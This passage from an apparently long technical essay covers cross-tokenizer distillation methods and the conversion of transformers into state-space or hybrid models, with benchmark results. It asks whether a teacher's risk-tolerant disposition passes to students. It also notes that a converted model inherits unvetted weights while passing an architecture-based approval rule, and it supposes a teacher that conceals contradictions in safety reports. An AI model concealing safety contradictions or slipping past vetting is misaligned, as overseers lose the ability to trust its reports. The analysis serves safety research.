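X-Token comes in two versions. P-KL, the one just described, projects every token. H-KL keeps GOLD's division and adds the closest available pairs, such as "Hundreds" with "Hund". The developer chooses between them by checking whether tokens that matter for the task are missing from the shared set. With the Qwen teacher, P-KL averaged 38.9% over five tests and H-KL 35.3%. With Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model whose tokenizer keeps the multi-digit numbers, H-KL scored higher, at 39.2% to P-KL's 37.5%.

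### Building a set of outcomes both models can score

Yang and colleagues' Common-Support Distillation (CSD) removes that choice. For each chunk, it lists the outcomes that both models can assign a probability to and groups all other outcomes into a single remainder.

If a chunk has one token on each side, the list contains all the tokens the vocabularies share. For a chunk that only one model splits, CSD fixes all the tokens but the last and lets the last one vary. Suppose the text contains "120", which the student writes as one token and the teacher as "1", "2", "0". After "1" and "2", the teacher has a probability for every final digit, so CSD can compare ten numbers, from 120 to 129:

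$$P_{\text{teacher}}(12d) = p(1) \times p(2 \mid 1) \times p(d \mid 12)$$

If the first two factors are 0.5 and 0.8, and the teacher then gives "0" a probability of 0.7 and "5" a probability of 0.2, the products are 0.28 for "120" and 0.08 for "125". ALM would use only the 0.28. CSD also compares the 0.08 with the student's probability for "125". It can't do the same for "130", because getting the teacher's probabilities after "1" and "3" would require running the teacher again, so it includes "130" in the remainder.

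If both models split the chunk, as with "Hund" and "reds" against "Hundred" and "s", CSD keeps only the text that occurred, as ALM does. Such chunks made up at most 1.6% of all chunks in any pair of models Yang and colleagues tested. When they added alternatives for these chunks too, training took about three to four times as long and the scores fell slightly.

A developer can also remove the mismatch before distillation by giving the student the teacher's vocabulary, as Li and colleagues did with Pythia. They learned a numerical description of each token from the tokens that tend to appear near it, used these descriptions to match each new token to the closest old one, and gave the new token the old one's weights as a starting point. About 5,000 training steps then restored the model's performance. This method allows ordinary logit distillation, but it changes the student's tokenizer and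 its input and output layers, and an overseer might reasonably want to review those changes.

### What the benchmarks say

Yang and colleagues compared the methods using two students and two teachers from other model families. They trained every student on the same public text, which the teachers had not written, so the teachers affected the result only through their probabilities. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on five tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming.

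| Method | Qwen3-4B to Llama-3.2-1B | Phi-4-mini to Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-4B to Gemma3-1B | Phi-4-mini to Gemma3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same text, no teacher | 30.8 | 30.8 | 25.2 | 25.2 |
| ULD | 29.2 | 32.5 | 21.5 | 23.7 |
| GOLD | 31.0 | 35.0 | 22.2 | 21.5 |
| ALM | 31.9 | 32.5 | 26.4 | 27.2 |
| X-Token | 32.5 | 35.2 | 27.0 | 23.6 |
| CSD | 33.8 | 35.8 | 27.7 | 29.0 |

CSD scored highest in all four settings, beating the strongest alternative by 0.7 to 1.8 points. It also beat distillation from a larger model in the student's own family, which averaged 31.0% for Llama and 26.5% for Gemma. So a different tokenizer need not be much of an obstacle if the teacher is good enough to make up for it.

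A poor method of comparing the teacher with the student can give worse results than training with no teacher, as ULD did in three of the four settings. With Gemma as the student, GOLD scored zero on the programming test with both teachers. Yang and colleagues suggest this happened because common combinations of line breaks, spaces and punctuation were missing from the shared vocabulary, and a Python program with the wrong line breaks doesn't run.

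The students remained far behind their teachers, which averaged 64.9% (Qwen) and 60.3% (Phi). Phi, the weaker teacher, produced the better students. With a larger student, Llama-3.1-8B, most of the improvement came from training on the text without a teacher, which raised its average over four tests from 47.2% to 54.6%. CSD raised it to 56.7% with a Qwen teacher and 59.0% with a Phi teacher.

Sreenivas and colleagues ran similar experiments for X-Token. Their averages aren't comparable with those in the table because they used a different fifth test. With the Qwen teacher and the Llama student, GOLD scored only 2.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A student trained without a teacher scored 10.3%, ULD 14.6% and X-Token 15.5%. This fits the explanation about numbers, since GOLD performed well with the Phi teacher. In a shorter comparison, X-Token scored 0.6 points higher than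 CDM and took about a seventh of the time per step.

The evidence that some methods fail is stronger than the evidence for which method is best. X-Token and CSD come from largely the same group at Nvidia, each came out ahead in the paper that introduced it, and some of the leads are below one point. But it is fairly clear that a developer can get useful training from the probabilities of a teacher with a different tokenizer, and that losing track of which teacher tokens correspond to which student tokens can substantially hurt the student's performance.

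### When the student writes the text

In on-policy distillation, the developer also has to split the student's answer again with the teacher's tokenizer before the teacher can score it. If a chunk has two student tokens, the developer has to share the teacher's single score for that chunk between them.

Niu and colleagues divide a chunk's reward among its tokens in proportion to the logarithm of the student's own probabilities, so less likely tokens get a larger share. In the "Hundreds" example, the total reward for the chunk is $\log(0.40/0.28)$, or about 0.36. The student gave "Hundred" a probability of 0.4 and "s" a probability of 0.7, so "Hundred" receives a reward of 0.26 and "s" receives 0.10. ALM and CDM, the two fixed-text methods, fell about five points short of Niu and colleagues' on-policy stage. That comparison changed both the source of the text and the way of matching tokens,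 so it doesn't show which mattered more.

Niu and colleagues use only the teacher's probability for what the student wrote. In *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) try to carry over the teacher's whole distribution. They assign each teacher token's probability to the longest student token it begins with. Suppose this time the teacher has whole tokens for "Hundreds" and "Hundred", with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, while the student can only start both words with "Hund". The student's target for "Hund" is then 0.6. If the student writes "Hund", its targets for the next token are two thirds for "reds" and one third for "red", so the two steps together preserve the teacher's probabilities for both words.

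The conversion is exact at more than 99% of positions. It fails when one student token covers several teacher tokens, and a correction then gives a lower bound on the probability. Without the correction, some students would learn to reason indefinitely, because the marker that ends their reasoning was one token for the student and three for the teacher.

Wang and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3.5-2B as the student and three larger teachers, Qwen3-32B, GLM-Z1-9B and MiniMax-M2.7. The student started at 24.7% on six mathematics and programming tests and reached 39.0%, 41.5% and 38.7% with the respective teachers. The strongest competing method was 3.7, 6.6 and 5.9 points behind. These margins probably overstate the new method's advantage, because its scores come from the best of three divergences, while the competing on-policy methods kept their published settings. With the default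 divergence, its leads were 0.5, 3.7 and 1.0 points.

The exactness also caused an unexpected failure in Python, where the number of spaces at the start of a line affects the program's meaning. Tokenizers group these spaces differently. With GLM-Z1-9B as the teacher, the student began to copy the teacher's grouping and made indentation errors, and the share of its programs that passed their tests fell from 49% to 9%. Its performance in mathematics stayed stable, so an evaluation limited to mathematics would have missed the problem. Withholding the teacher's probabilities wherever the student wrote only spaces or tabs prevented the collapse, although this affected just 3.5% of the aligned positions in code. Withholding them at the same number of randomly chosen positions did not prevent it.

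### More coverage can make the student worse

In *Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a student learns more when the teacher can score more of the student's text, using three teacher–student pairs. They began with a strict method that uses only chunks where the teacher and student each have one token, and compares only the tokens both vocabularies contain. Even this method covered 86% to 97% of the tokens the students wrote. At those positions, the shared tokens held at least 99% of the teacher's probability on average.

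Hou and colleagues next added a loss for the remaining chunks, based on the squared difference between the two models' log-probabilities, which brought coverage to 100%. They tried six weights for the added loss with each of the three pairs, and accuracy fell in all 18 cases, by 0.27 to 1.20 points. The added loss's corrections were nearly unrelated in direction to those from the strict loss, or partly opposed to them, and grew relatively larger as training went on. They conclude that developers should care more about the reliability of the teacher's signal than its coverage.

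The result applies most clearly to the loss they added. Yang and colleagues also used multi-token chunks, but on fixed text, where they seemed to help. Giving the chunks five times the weight raised the average from 32.9% to 33.8%. The results may differ because Yang and colleagues' loss compares probabilities within a list of outcomes and is less sensitive to very small probabilities than a squared difference of logarithms. The whitespace failure does support the broader point, since the teacher could score the harmful positions exactly.

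Hou and colleagues also found that comparing the teacher and student on only the 16 shared tokens with the highest probability under the student preserved at least 96% of the improvement. Yang and colleagues got a similar result on fixed text. Using only the teacher's 16 most likely tokens lowered the average by 0.6 points and halved the training time.

### Could the probabilities carry a disposition as well?

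Suppose an AI agent at a chemical plant notices high pressure in a tank, and its next word could be "check", "warn" or "proceed". Two teachers with different attitudes to risk might give these probabilities:

| Next word | Cautious teacher | Risk-tolerant teacher |
|---|---|---|
| check | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| warn | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| proceed | 0.1 | 0.5 |

If the training text says "check", ALM gives the student the same target from both teachers, because both give that word 0.4 and everything else 0.6. ULD also gives the same target, because both sorted lists are 0.5, 0.4, 0.1. CSD, X-Token and byte-prefix marginalisation would all give different targets, as long as both vocabularies have tokens for the three words. A method that preserves more of the teacher's alternatives could transmit more of the teacher's disposition.

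This is an inference from the form of the losses, since the experiments described here mostly measured accuracy.

Two results make the inference more plausible. Yang and colleagues distilled Qwen3-14B into an instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, once with ALM and once with CSD, using the same data. The student started at 74.5% on a strict instruction-following test. ALM lowered its score to 70.1% and CSD raised it to 76.7%, although ALM gave the better score on GSM8K. CSD, which preserved more alternatives, brought the student closer to its teacher on the instruction-following test. That test measures a skill more than a preference, but it concerns how a model responds to people.

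Wang and colleagues found that students also learned when to stop writing from their teachers. Before distillation, the student hit the length limit on 97% of 2026 AIME problems. After distillation from Qwen3-32B, this fell to 34%. GLM-Z1-9B never hit the limit, and its student did so on only 8% of problems. MiniMax-M2.7 often ran too long, and so did its students. Stopping in time is much simpler than being cautious about people's safety, and the method included a special step to transfer it. Still, this behavior transferred between models with different tokenizers through the teacher's probabilities alone.

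A cruder method might still pass a disposition to the student. ALM misses the difference between the two teachers when the text contains "check", but it would detect it in another text that contained "warn". Over millions of examples, it could gradually convey much of what CSD conveys at once. Limiting the comparison to 16 tokens wouldn't do much to prevent this, because all three words would probably be among them.

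The whitespace problem was simple to solve because Wang and colleagues could identify the harmful tokens from the student's tokenizer before training. But a tokenizer doesn't show where a teacher's probabilities reflect its tolerance of risk.

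## How is a transformer turned into a state-space or linear-attention model?

A developer who has the teacher's weights, not just its outputs, can convert the teacher itself by replacing its attention operation with one that needs less compute. The developer then retrains the model until it works about as well as before. This is possible because attention and state-space models are closely related mathematically. Much of the evidence on distillation between architectures comes from such conversions.

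### From attention to a running state

In each attention layer, the model multiplies a token's internal vector by three weight matrices to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The layer compares the current token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, and the better the match, the more of that token's value goes into the output:

$$o_t = \frac{\sum_{i \le t} w_{ti} \, v_i}{\sum_{i \le t} w_{ti}}, \qquad w_{ti} = e^{k_i^\top q_t / \sqrt{d}}$$

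Here $d$ is the number of entries in each vector. The exponential and the division make up the softmax, which turns the matches into positive weights that add up to one. Because of the exponential, the model has to compare each new query with every earlier key separately, so it has to store all of those keys.

Without the softmax, the weight is just the product of key and query, and the query comes out of the sum:

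$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} v_i \, (k_i^\top q_t) = \Big( \sum_{i \le t} v_i k_i^\top \Big) q_t = S_t q_t$$

The matrix $S_t$ is a running total. The model can update it at each token and then discard the key and value:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$$

In linear attention, if the key and value vectors have 128 numbers each, the state has 16,384 numbers however long the text is. A standard attention layer stores 256 numbers for every token, so it takes more memory than the linear-attention state once the text reaches 65 tokens.

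This saving means that separate values can get mixed together. Suppose a text gives a valve's setting as 5 and later as 7, and the model stores both under the same unit-length key. Linear attention adds the two values, so a query for that key returns 12. A standard attention layer would have kept the two entries separate.

Mamba-2, the version of Mamba used in most recent conversions to that design, shrinks the old state at every token by a factor $a_t$ between 0 and 1, which it computes from the token itself:

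$$S_t = a_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$$

With a total decay of 0.9 between the two settings, the query returns 11.5, which is still wrong. Gated DeltaNet, another popular design, also corrects what the state already holds for the key:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t \, (v_t - \alpha_t r_t) \, k_t^\top, \qquad r_t = S_{t-1} k_t$$

Here $r_t$ is what the state currently returns for this key. The update removes a fraction $\beta_t$ of it before writing the new value, so with $\beta_t$ close to 1 the query returns about 7. The factor $\alpha_t$ decays the whole state, as in Mamba-2.

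The state has a fixed size under all of these rules. A state with 128 columns can keep at most 128 keys completely separate, and any more will overlap and mix their values together. This is why these models have trouble recalling details from long texts.

### The steps of a conversion

Most of the techniques come from two 2024 projects, MOHAWK and "The Mamba in the Llama". According to the *Attention Bridge* paper by Wang and colleagues, MOHAWK trained a Mamba student to match first the teacher's attention matrices, then its hidden states (the vectors that pass between layers), and finally its output probabilities, while "The Mamba in the Llama" copied the teacher's attention weights into the corresponding parts of Mamba. A later method, RADLADS, combined weight copying with matching hidden states and output probabilities, and several newer methods build on it.

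A standard conversion now has four steps:

1. The developer copies the teacher's weights. The matrices that produced queries, keys and values now produce the vectors that read from the state, address it and fill it. The feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, carry over unchanged, as do the layers that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits.
2. The developer trains each new layer to reproduce the output of the attention layer it replaced, and freezes everything else.
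3. The developer trains the whole model to match the teacher's next-token probabilities, usually on ordinary web text.
4. The developer fine-tunes the model, often on longer texts.

The second step minimises the squared difference between the teacher's hidden state $h$ and the student's $\hat{h}$ at each converted layer $\ell$, averaged over the $T$ tokens of a text:

$$L_{\text{match}}(\ell) = \frac{\| \hat{h}_{\ell,1} - h_{\ell,1} \|^2 + \dots + \| \hat{h}_{\ell,T} - h_{\ell,T} \|^2}{T}$$

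Each layer can do well on this measure while the whole model does badly, because small errors in one layer change the input to the next. The third step deals with this problem. *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 100 million tokens for the second step and 600 million for the third.

This can be enough to preserve performance on short texts. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (Chen, Thai and colleagues, 2026) tested a RADLADS conversion of Qwen3-1.7B with no attention layers left. It scored 56.0% on common-sense questions, against 58.5% for the teacher. But it found a fact planted in a long text 64.1% of the time at 8,000 tokens and 2.0% at 32,000, while the teacher found it nearly every time at both lengths.

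### Pythia-1B as a Mamba model

Moudgil and colleagues removed all the attention from Pythia-1B in two stages. The two stages together took 10 billion tokens, about 3% of the number used to pretrain the teacher.

The first stage dealt with the softmax. Linear attention can imitate the exponential if it first transforms queries and keys with a suitable function $\phi$:

$$\exp(q^\top k) \approx \phi(q)^\top \phi(k)$$

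An exact match would need infinitely long vectors, so the researchers trained a small network to approximate $\phi$, following an earlier method, Hedgehog. They froze all the weights copied from the teacher and trained the remaining weights on one billion tokens to make each layer's output point in the same direction as the teacher's.

The second stage added Mamba's other components: the decay, a short convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens, and a gate that scales the output. These were initialized to have no effect, so the model began the stage as the linear-attention model from the first stage, and training could gradually put the new components to use. The two stages took about 33 hours on one machine with eight A100 GPUs.

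| Model | Perplexity | Average of ten tests (%) | Lambada (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B (teacher) | 13.86 | 45.3 | 42.1 |
| Hedgehog (linear attention only) | 14.89 | 41.5 | 30.6 |
| Converted Mamba model | 14.01 | 42.6 | 32.7 |

The student's perplexity is very close to the teacher's, but it makes the conversion look better than it was, because the student had just trained on more than a full pass through the web text collection that the test passages came from. The teacher did not get this extra training. The average over the ten tests fell by 2.7 points, and more than a third of that drop came from Lambada, where the model must supply the last word of a passage. In about 80% of the passages, that word has already appeared, so the test rewards recall of earlier text.

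The added Mamba components account for only 0.42 points of the 0.88-point improvement in perplexity over the Hedgehog baseline, and moving more tokens to the second stage accounts for the other 0.46. The baseline split its tokens evenly between the stages, and with the same split the full Mamba version reached a perplexity of 14.47. Adding the trainable decay and the rest of the state-space operation lowered perplexity by 0.14, and the gate lowered it by 0.28. The convolution did not change perplexity.

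Both stages were necessary. Without the second, perplexity was 25.71, and without the first it was 15.74. Even 15.74 is far better than the figure of over 100 from direct distillation into Mamba, which suggests that putting the copied weights in the right places did most of the work. Perplexity was also still falling as the budget grew, from 16.34 with one billion tokens to 15.05 with three billion and 14.01 with ten. (These results replace those of an earlier version, in which a programming error had kept the decay from training properly.)

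The second stage used 90% of the tokens and trained the student to predict ordinary web text, without using the teacher's probabilities. Whatever the student kept from the teacher therefore came through the copied weights and the short first stage, which makes "distillation" a slightly misleading name for this process.

### Setting the parts that attention doesn't have

Attention has nothing that corresponds to the decay and the gates, so copying its weights cannot supply values for them. In *Taylor-Calibrate*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) copied the attention weights of Qwen2.5-3B into a model with some Gated DeltaNet layers and left the new parts at their default settings. Before any training, the resulting model had a perplexity of 37,337, so its predictions were close to useless.

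Their method works out sensible settings from the teacher's attention patterns. If an attention head (one of the parallel units in a layer) looks back $\bar{n}$ tokens on average, the new layer should forget half of its state after $\bar{n}$ tokens, so the decay per token is

$$\alpha = 2^{-1/\bar{n}}$$

A head that looks back 100 tokens on average gets a decay of about 0.993. A head that focuses on a few tokens writes to the state more strongly than one that spreads its attention widely. Combining these settings with a short round of layer matching brought perplexity to 424, compared with 2,016 for layer matching alone and about 22,470 for the settings alone.

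A better starting point mostly reduces the amount of training needed. In several representative runs, Zhou and colleagues reached the same quality with 4.9 to 9.2 times fewer tokens. By 700 million tokens, the difference on short tests was small. A converted Qwen3-8B averaged 69.4% with the default starting point and 70.0% with theirs, compared with 70.7% for the teacher.

### Keeping some of the attention

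Many developers respond to weak recall by converting only some of the layers. The resulting hybrid typically keeps attention in about a quarter of its layers. These layers still store data for every token, so memory grows with the length of the text, but about four times more slowly than in the original model.

The student's quality depends on which layers keep their attention. Li and colleagues convert every layer, then put back one original attention layer at a time, train briefly, and measure how much closer the student's probabilities come to the teacher's. They keep attention in the layers where it helps most. With a quarter of the layers kept, their version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 85.8% on RULER, a set of long-text tests, against 94.5% for the teacher. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost far more, falling from 87.4% to 54.1%.

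Chen and colleagues' recipe, HALO, uses a rule that needs less compute. They replace one attention layer at a time and keep the layers whose loss hurts recall a lot and common sense only a little. When they converted Qwen3-1.7B this way, the model scored 94.1% on finding a planted fact at 32,000 tokens, compared with 68.2% when they spaced the attention layers evenly. Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, object that such rules judge each layer in isolation, although two layers may do the same job or depend on each other. Their method blends each layer's original attention with its linear replacement and adjusts the blend in all layers together, while everything else stays frozen. It needs about 20 million tokens, compared with 234 million for HALO's selection.

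HALO uses 2.3 billion tokens in total, whereas "The Mamba in the Llama" used 20 billion. HALO also changes how the model represents each token's position. With this change, the student found a fact planted in 128,000 tokens of text 79.9% of the time, compared with 38.6% for its teacher.

Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026) argue in *On-Policy Attention Linearization* that earlier conversions prepare a model poorly for writing long answers. The third step gives the student no practice at continuing its own text. When the student does so, an early mistake also changes the state that every later prediction depends on. The students sometimes repeated themselves or drifted into unrelated prose.

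Their recipe, OPAL, adds a long round of on-policy distillation with the original transformer as the teacher. The hybrid first writes 512 tokens at a time. Whenever it stops getting closer to the teacher, the length doubles, up to 32,000 tokens. OPAL uses about three billion tokens, of which the student writes two billion. Raje and colleagues tested it against the model that Chen and colleagues had released, which came from the same teacher:

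| Conversion of Qwen3-4B | Training tokens | Retrieval, student / teacher (%) | Mathematics, student / teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HALO | 2.3 billion | 58.0 / 99.9 | 6.4 / 58.5 |
| OPAL | 3 billion | 100.0 / 99.9 | 67.6 / 81.1 |

(The teacher has two mathematics scores because the HALO model did not train with the teacher's long reasoning mode, so Raje and colleagues compared it with the teacher answering without that mode.)

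The table overstates how much better OPAL is as a general recipe. OPAL's on-policy prompts included mathematics problems and retrieval tasks, while HALO used only educational web text for training. HALO's retrieval score is lower here than in Chen and colleagues' tests because many of the retrieval tasks here involve several planted facts. Two tables in the OPAL paper give different scores for the same models on some mathematics competitions, so the averages are only approximate. OPAL's student kept only 87% of its teacher's performance on common-sense tests.

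A controlled comparison gives better evidence for the on-policy stage. Raje and colleagues trained the same half-converted student with the same mix of prompts and varied only the source of the training text. After 400 million tokens, the student trained on its own text solved 33.3% of problems from the 2024 AIME competition, compared with 17.5% when trained on the teacher's text and 17.1% when trained on text from the datasets.

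The same recipe worked with Mamba-3, a newer state-space design, in place of Gated DeltaNet. With half as much on-policy training, the Mamba-3 hybrid scored 50.0% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 52.5% for the fully trained Gated DeltaNet version and 73.8% for the teacher. The hybrids therefore keep most of the teacher's ability to reason through competition problems, even though most of the layers have changed. None of these recipes is designed to preserve the teacher's conversational manner or refusals, and Chen and colleagues warn that conversion may weaken them.

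### How much of the teacher remains

Llama-3.1-8B is a typical mid-sized transformer, with 32 layers and internal vectors of 4,096 numbers. In each layer, the query and output matrices have 4,096 × 4,096 weights each, and the key and value matrices have 4,096 × 1,024 each. That makes 41.9 million attention weights per layer. The whole model has:

| Part | Weights | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1.34 billion | 17% |
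| Feed-forward layers | 5.64 billion | 70% |
| Token input and output layers | 1.05 billion | 13% |
| Total | 8.03 billion | 100% |

A developer who replaces every attention layer in a model of this shape can copy 83% of the weights without using any from those layers. A developer who keeps a quarter of the attention layers can copy about 87%. In practice the share is higher, because the usual recipes also copy the attention matrices from the replaced layers and start only the decay, the gates and a few other parts from scratch.

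The later steps usually train the whole model, so the copied weights change. But this training is short. HALO uses 2.3 billion tokens, less than 0.01% of the number used to pretrain its teachers. Moudgil and colleagues kept the token input and output layers frozen throughout, so those layers remain identical to the teacher's.

The converted model therefore has a new architecture, but most of its weights come from the teacher's pretraining and from whatever later training shaped the teacher's behaviour. A reviewer who inspected its code would correctly find a Mamba model or a Gated DeltaNet hybrid, and could approve it under a rule about architectures. If nobody had vetted the teacher's training, the conversion would not make up for that. R1's students, by contrast, started from Qwen and Llama weights and took only text from R1.

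Copying the teacher's weights limits what conversions can show about the effect of architecture. If a converted student were as risk-tolerant as its teacher, the copied weights would be enough to explain it. Shared starting weights also affect whether traits pass from teacher to student through seemingly unrelated data.

### A component that does little of the work

The converted model may also depend less on its new architecture than its name implies. In *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods*, Benfeghoul, Delgado and colleagues (2025) examined hybrids that use two kinds of attention in each layer: softmax attention for a short window of recent tokens (64 in the researchers' own conversions) and linear attention for all earlier tokens. The researchers switched off one or both kinds and measured the average score on six tests of common sense and knowledge.

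| Active operations | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73.0 | 71.3 | 68.3 |
| Window and linear attention | 71.1 | 67.6 | 65.5 |
| Window only | 71.5 | 66.1 | 65.6 |
| Linear attention only | 34.0 | 33.6 | 34.8 |
| Neither | 33.9 | 34.2 | 34.4 |

The Llama-3.1-8B hybrid came from the developers of LoLCATs, a well-known conversion method, and Benfeghoul and colleagues trained the other two. Removing linear attention slightly improved the score in two of the three hybrids and lowered it by 1.5 points in the third, Llama-3-8B. With linear attention alone, the models did about as well as with no attention at all, which leaves a model unable to combine information from different tokens. The hybrids had lost little performance because nearly all of it came from the small part of the original attention they kept.

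The training objective seems to be the main reason the linear part learns little. LoLCATs trains the combined output of the window and the linear part to match the teacher's attention, and the window already supplies most of what is needed. Benfeghoul and colleagues instead trained the linear part of a Mistral-7B conversion to match the teacher by itself. Tested alone before any fine-tuning, that linear part scored 47.2%, against 35.4% with the combined objective. They also propose randomly switching off the window during training to make the model use both parts.

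The problem went unnoticed because of the choice of tests. Li and colleagues found that a window of only 16 tokens is enough for strong performance on common-sense questions, which are short, so a model can pass such tests without using its long-range component.

Benfeghoul and colleagues did not examine hybrids that keep attention in separate layers, as HALO and OPAL do, so their result may not apply to such hybrids. But the same concern applies to any study that attributes an outcome to a new architecture. If a hybrid kept or lost some disposition, researchers would need to switch off each component in turn to tell which one was responsible.

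### Students that inherit no weights

The *Attention Bridge* experiments separate copying from training more cleanly. Wang and colleagues started every student from random weights and copied none from the teacher, so everything a student took from the teacher came through training.

The students did learn from more than the teacher's outputs. Mamba computes two vectors for each token, $B$ and $C$, which correspond to the key and the query. Wang and colleagues trained small networks to translate these into the teacher's keys and queries, and penalised the student for the difference:

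$$L_{\text{bridge}} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left( \left\| \phi_B(B^{(\ell)}) - K^{(g(\ell))} \right\|^2 + \left\| \phi_C(C^{(\ell)}) - Q^{(g(\ell))} \right\|^2 \right)$$

The translating networks are $\phi_B$ and $\phi_C$, and $g(\ell)$ pairs each of the student's $L$ layers with a teacher layer at a similar relative depth. The two models can therefore differ in depth and width, which would make it hard to copy weights directly. The developer discards the translating networks after training. After this stage, the student learns to match the teacher's output probabilities.

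The Mamba student reached a perplexity of 30.1 on web text after four billion tokens of the second stage, compared with 28.2 for its teacher, DistilGPT2, a transformer with 88 million weights. The gap was larger on text from other sources, where the student scored 50.1 against the teacher's 39.7 on one collection and 74.7 against 53.0 on Wikipedia text. So a small state-space model can come fairly close to a transformer without reusing any of its weights, at least on familiar text.

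Starting from scratch seems to lower accuracy at larger scales. Wang and colleagues also trained a student with roughly a billion weights on three billion tokens, and it averaged 41.8% on five common-sense tests. The converted Pythia model averaged 48.0% on the same tests with the same number of tokens. The comparison is rough because the two projects used different teachers and text, but it fits the idea that much of a converted model's ability comes from its inherited weights.

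Wang and colleagues experimented mostly on image classification, but two of their results are relevant to less familiar designs. Pairing the layers at random lowered accuracy only from 49.2% to 48.7%, so the method doesn't need an exact correspondence between the two networks. Imitating the teacher's internals for too long also lowered accuracy. With the full training set, a student that imitated them throughout reached 71.3%, while one that stopped after 50 of 300 rounds and then matched only the outputs reached 74.9%. This may be because a student with a different architecture eventually needs to solve the task differently from the teacher.

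Like the other conversion studies, the bridge experiments did not test whether a disposition comes along with the capability.

### When the teacher is the recurrent model

Under the hypothetical rule, the student would probably be a transformer and the teacher a less familiar architecture. Chen and colleagues designed HALO specifically for transformer teachers and say its use with other architectures needs further investigation. Most of the recipe would be hard to apply, although how hard depends on the teacher.

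The easiest case is a teacher with a linear state, such as Mamba. The equations above work in both directions. A developer can write out a Mamba layer's output as a weighted sum over earlier tokens:

$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} \left( \prod_{j=i+1}^{t} a_j \right) (k_i^\top q_t) \, v_i$$

The terms in brackets act like attention weights, though they can be negative and need not add up to one. The developer could copy the key, query and value matrices into a transformer and train its attention to imitate these weights. Standard attention has no direct counterpart to the decay, so the transformer would have to learn to give recent tokens more weight. The feed-forward layers would carry over as before. This conversion would raise the same problem of origin, because most of the approved transformer's parameters would come from the unvetted model.

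For a teacher whose state changes non-linearly, this sum doesn't exist. Such a teacher has no keys and queries to copy, so the *Attention Bridge* method would have nothing to align. *Taylor-Calibrate* also relies on the teacher's attention patterns, although a transformer student wouldn't have any decay to set. In principle, the developer could still match hidden states by training a translation between the two networks. But a teacher that passes information back from high layers to low ones, or runs some layers many times, may have no internal state that corresponds to a given transformer layer. Part of its computation might also need more consecutive steps than the transformer has layers.

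The three methods that use only the teacher's outputs would still work. This kind of transfer has long been done on a small scale. One project that Kim and Rush cited in 2016 had trained a non-recurrent network to imitate a recurrent one. The developer would probably start from an existing pretrained transformer, since training one from random weights is expensive. The student would then have an approved architecture and a separate origin, and only the training signal would connect it to the teacher.

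## Could an architecture keep a disposition out, and how would one tell?

A transformer that learns only from an unfamiliar teacher's outputs has none of the teacher's weights or unusual machinery. A developer might therefore hope that it acquires the teacher's skills without its attitude to risk. That hope rests on three premises:

1. The disposition depends on machinery or weights that the student lacks.
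2. The training signal does not carry the disposition in a form that the student can learn.
3. The capability does not depend on the same things as the disposition.

Suppose the teacher has an unusual memory component that tends to lose warnings, which makes the teacher reckless. A student without this component lacks the original cause of the recklessness, but it can still learn to leave out warnings if it trains on enough of the teacher's answers, which leave them out too. The student's architecture keeps the recklessness out only if the teacher's answers don't show it. If the component also makes the teacher good at long programming tasks, the student may lack both the recklessness and the skill.

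### What a fixed-size state cannot hold

An architecture can make some behaviour impossible, and memory is the clearest example. A state of $b$ bits has $2^b$ possible settings. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are $V^L$ possible texts of length $L$. If there are more texts than settings, at least two texts must leave the model in the same state, and the model then can't tell them apart. So a state can hold any text in full only up to a length of

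$$L \le \frac{b}{\log_2 V}$$

A state of one million 16-bit numbers has 16 million bits. With a vocabulary of $2^{17}$ (131,072) tokens, each arbitrary token takes up 17 bits, so the state can hold at most 941,176 of them. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved in *Repeat After Me* that a model's chance of repeating a random text correctly is below $2^b / V^L$, where $b$ is the size of the state in bits, $V$ is the vocabulary size and $L$ is the length of the text in tokens. For a text of 941,177 tokens, one more than the state can hold, the chance is below 1 in 512.

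The bound applies to arbitrary tokens. Ordinary text is partly predictable, so a model could compress it and hold more of it. But in practice, state-space models fail long before their states are full.

Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models with about 160 million weights each to repeat random strings of up to 300 letters. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the Mamba models. When the training strings had at most 50 letters, Mamba's accuracy dropped to zero almost as soon as the test strings got longer than that. A transformer with a position encoding designed for copying remained almost perfect on strings of up to 1,000 letters.

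They also tested Pythia transformers and Mamba models of similar sizes that other researchers had pretrained. Each model read a made-up phone book and had to give one person's number. With 70 or more entries, a transformer with 410 million weights did better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. Both families were trained on the same text with the same tokenizer, and the Mamba models were slightly better at predicting that text, so the architecture probably made the difference.

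Some small changes to the task removed Mamba's disadvantage. In one experiment, a model had to find a short sequence in a longer text and report what came next. Mamba did badly on long texts when it saw the sequence after the text, but perfectly when it saw the sequence first. In the second case it could store the sequence and ignore everything that didn't match.

An architecture with weak recall could keep out a disposition that depends on exact recall. For example, a teacher might compare each new safety report with reports from months earlier and conceal any contradictions. A student that can't recall the old reports can't do this, but it can't point out the contradictions either, so the developer loses a useful skill. The same weakness affected ordinary work in the experiments. Mamba and the transformer were about equally good at answering questions on short paragraphs, but Mamba's accuracy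 fell faster as the paragraphs got longer.

### A simple preference needs very little memory

In the earlier example, an AI agent at a chemical plant notices high pressure in a tank. The cautious teacher gave the next word "warn" a probability of 0.5 and "proceed" 0.1, and the risk-tolerant teacher gave them the reverse. Since $\log(0.5/0.1) \approx 1.61$, adding 1.61 to the cautious teacher's logit for "proceed" and subtracting 1.61 from its logit for "warn" produces the risk-tolerant teacher's probabilities.

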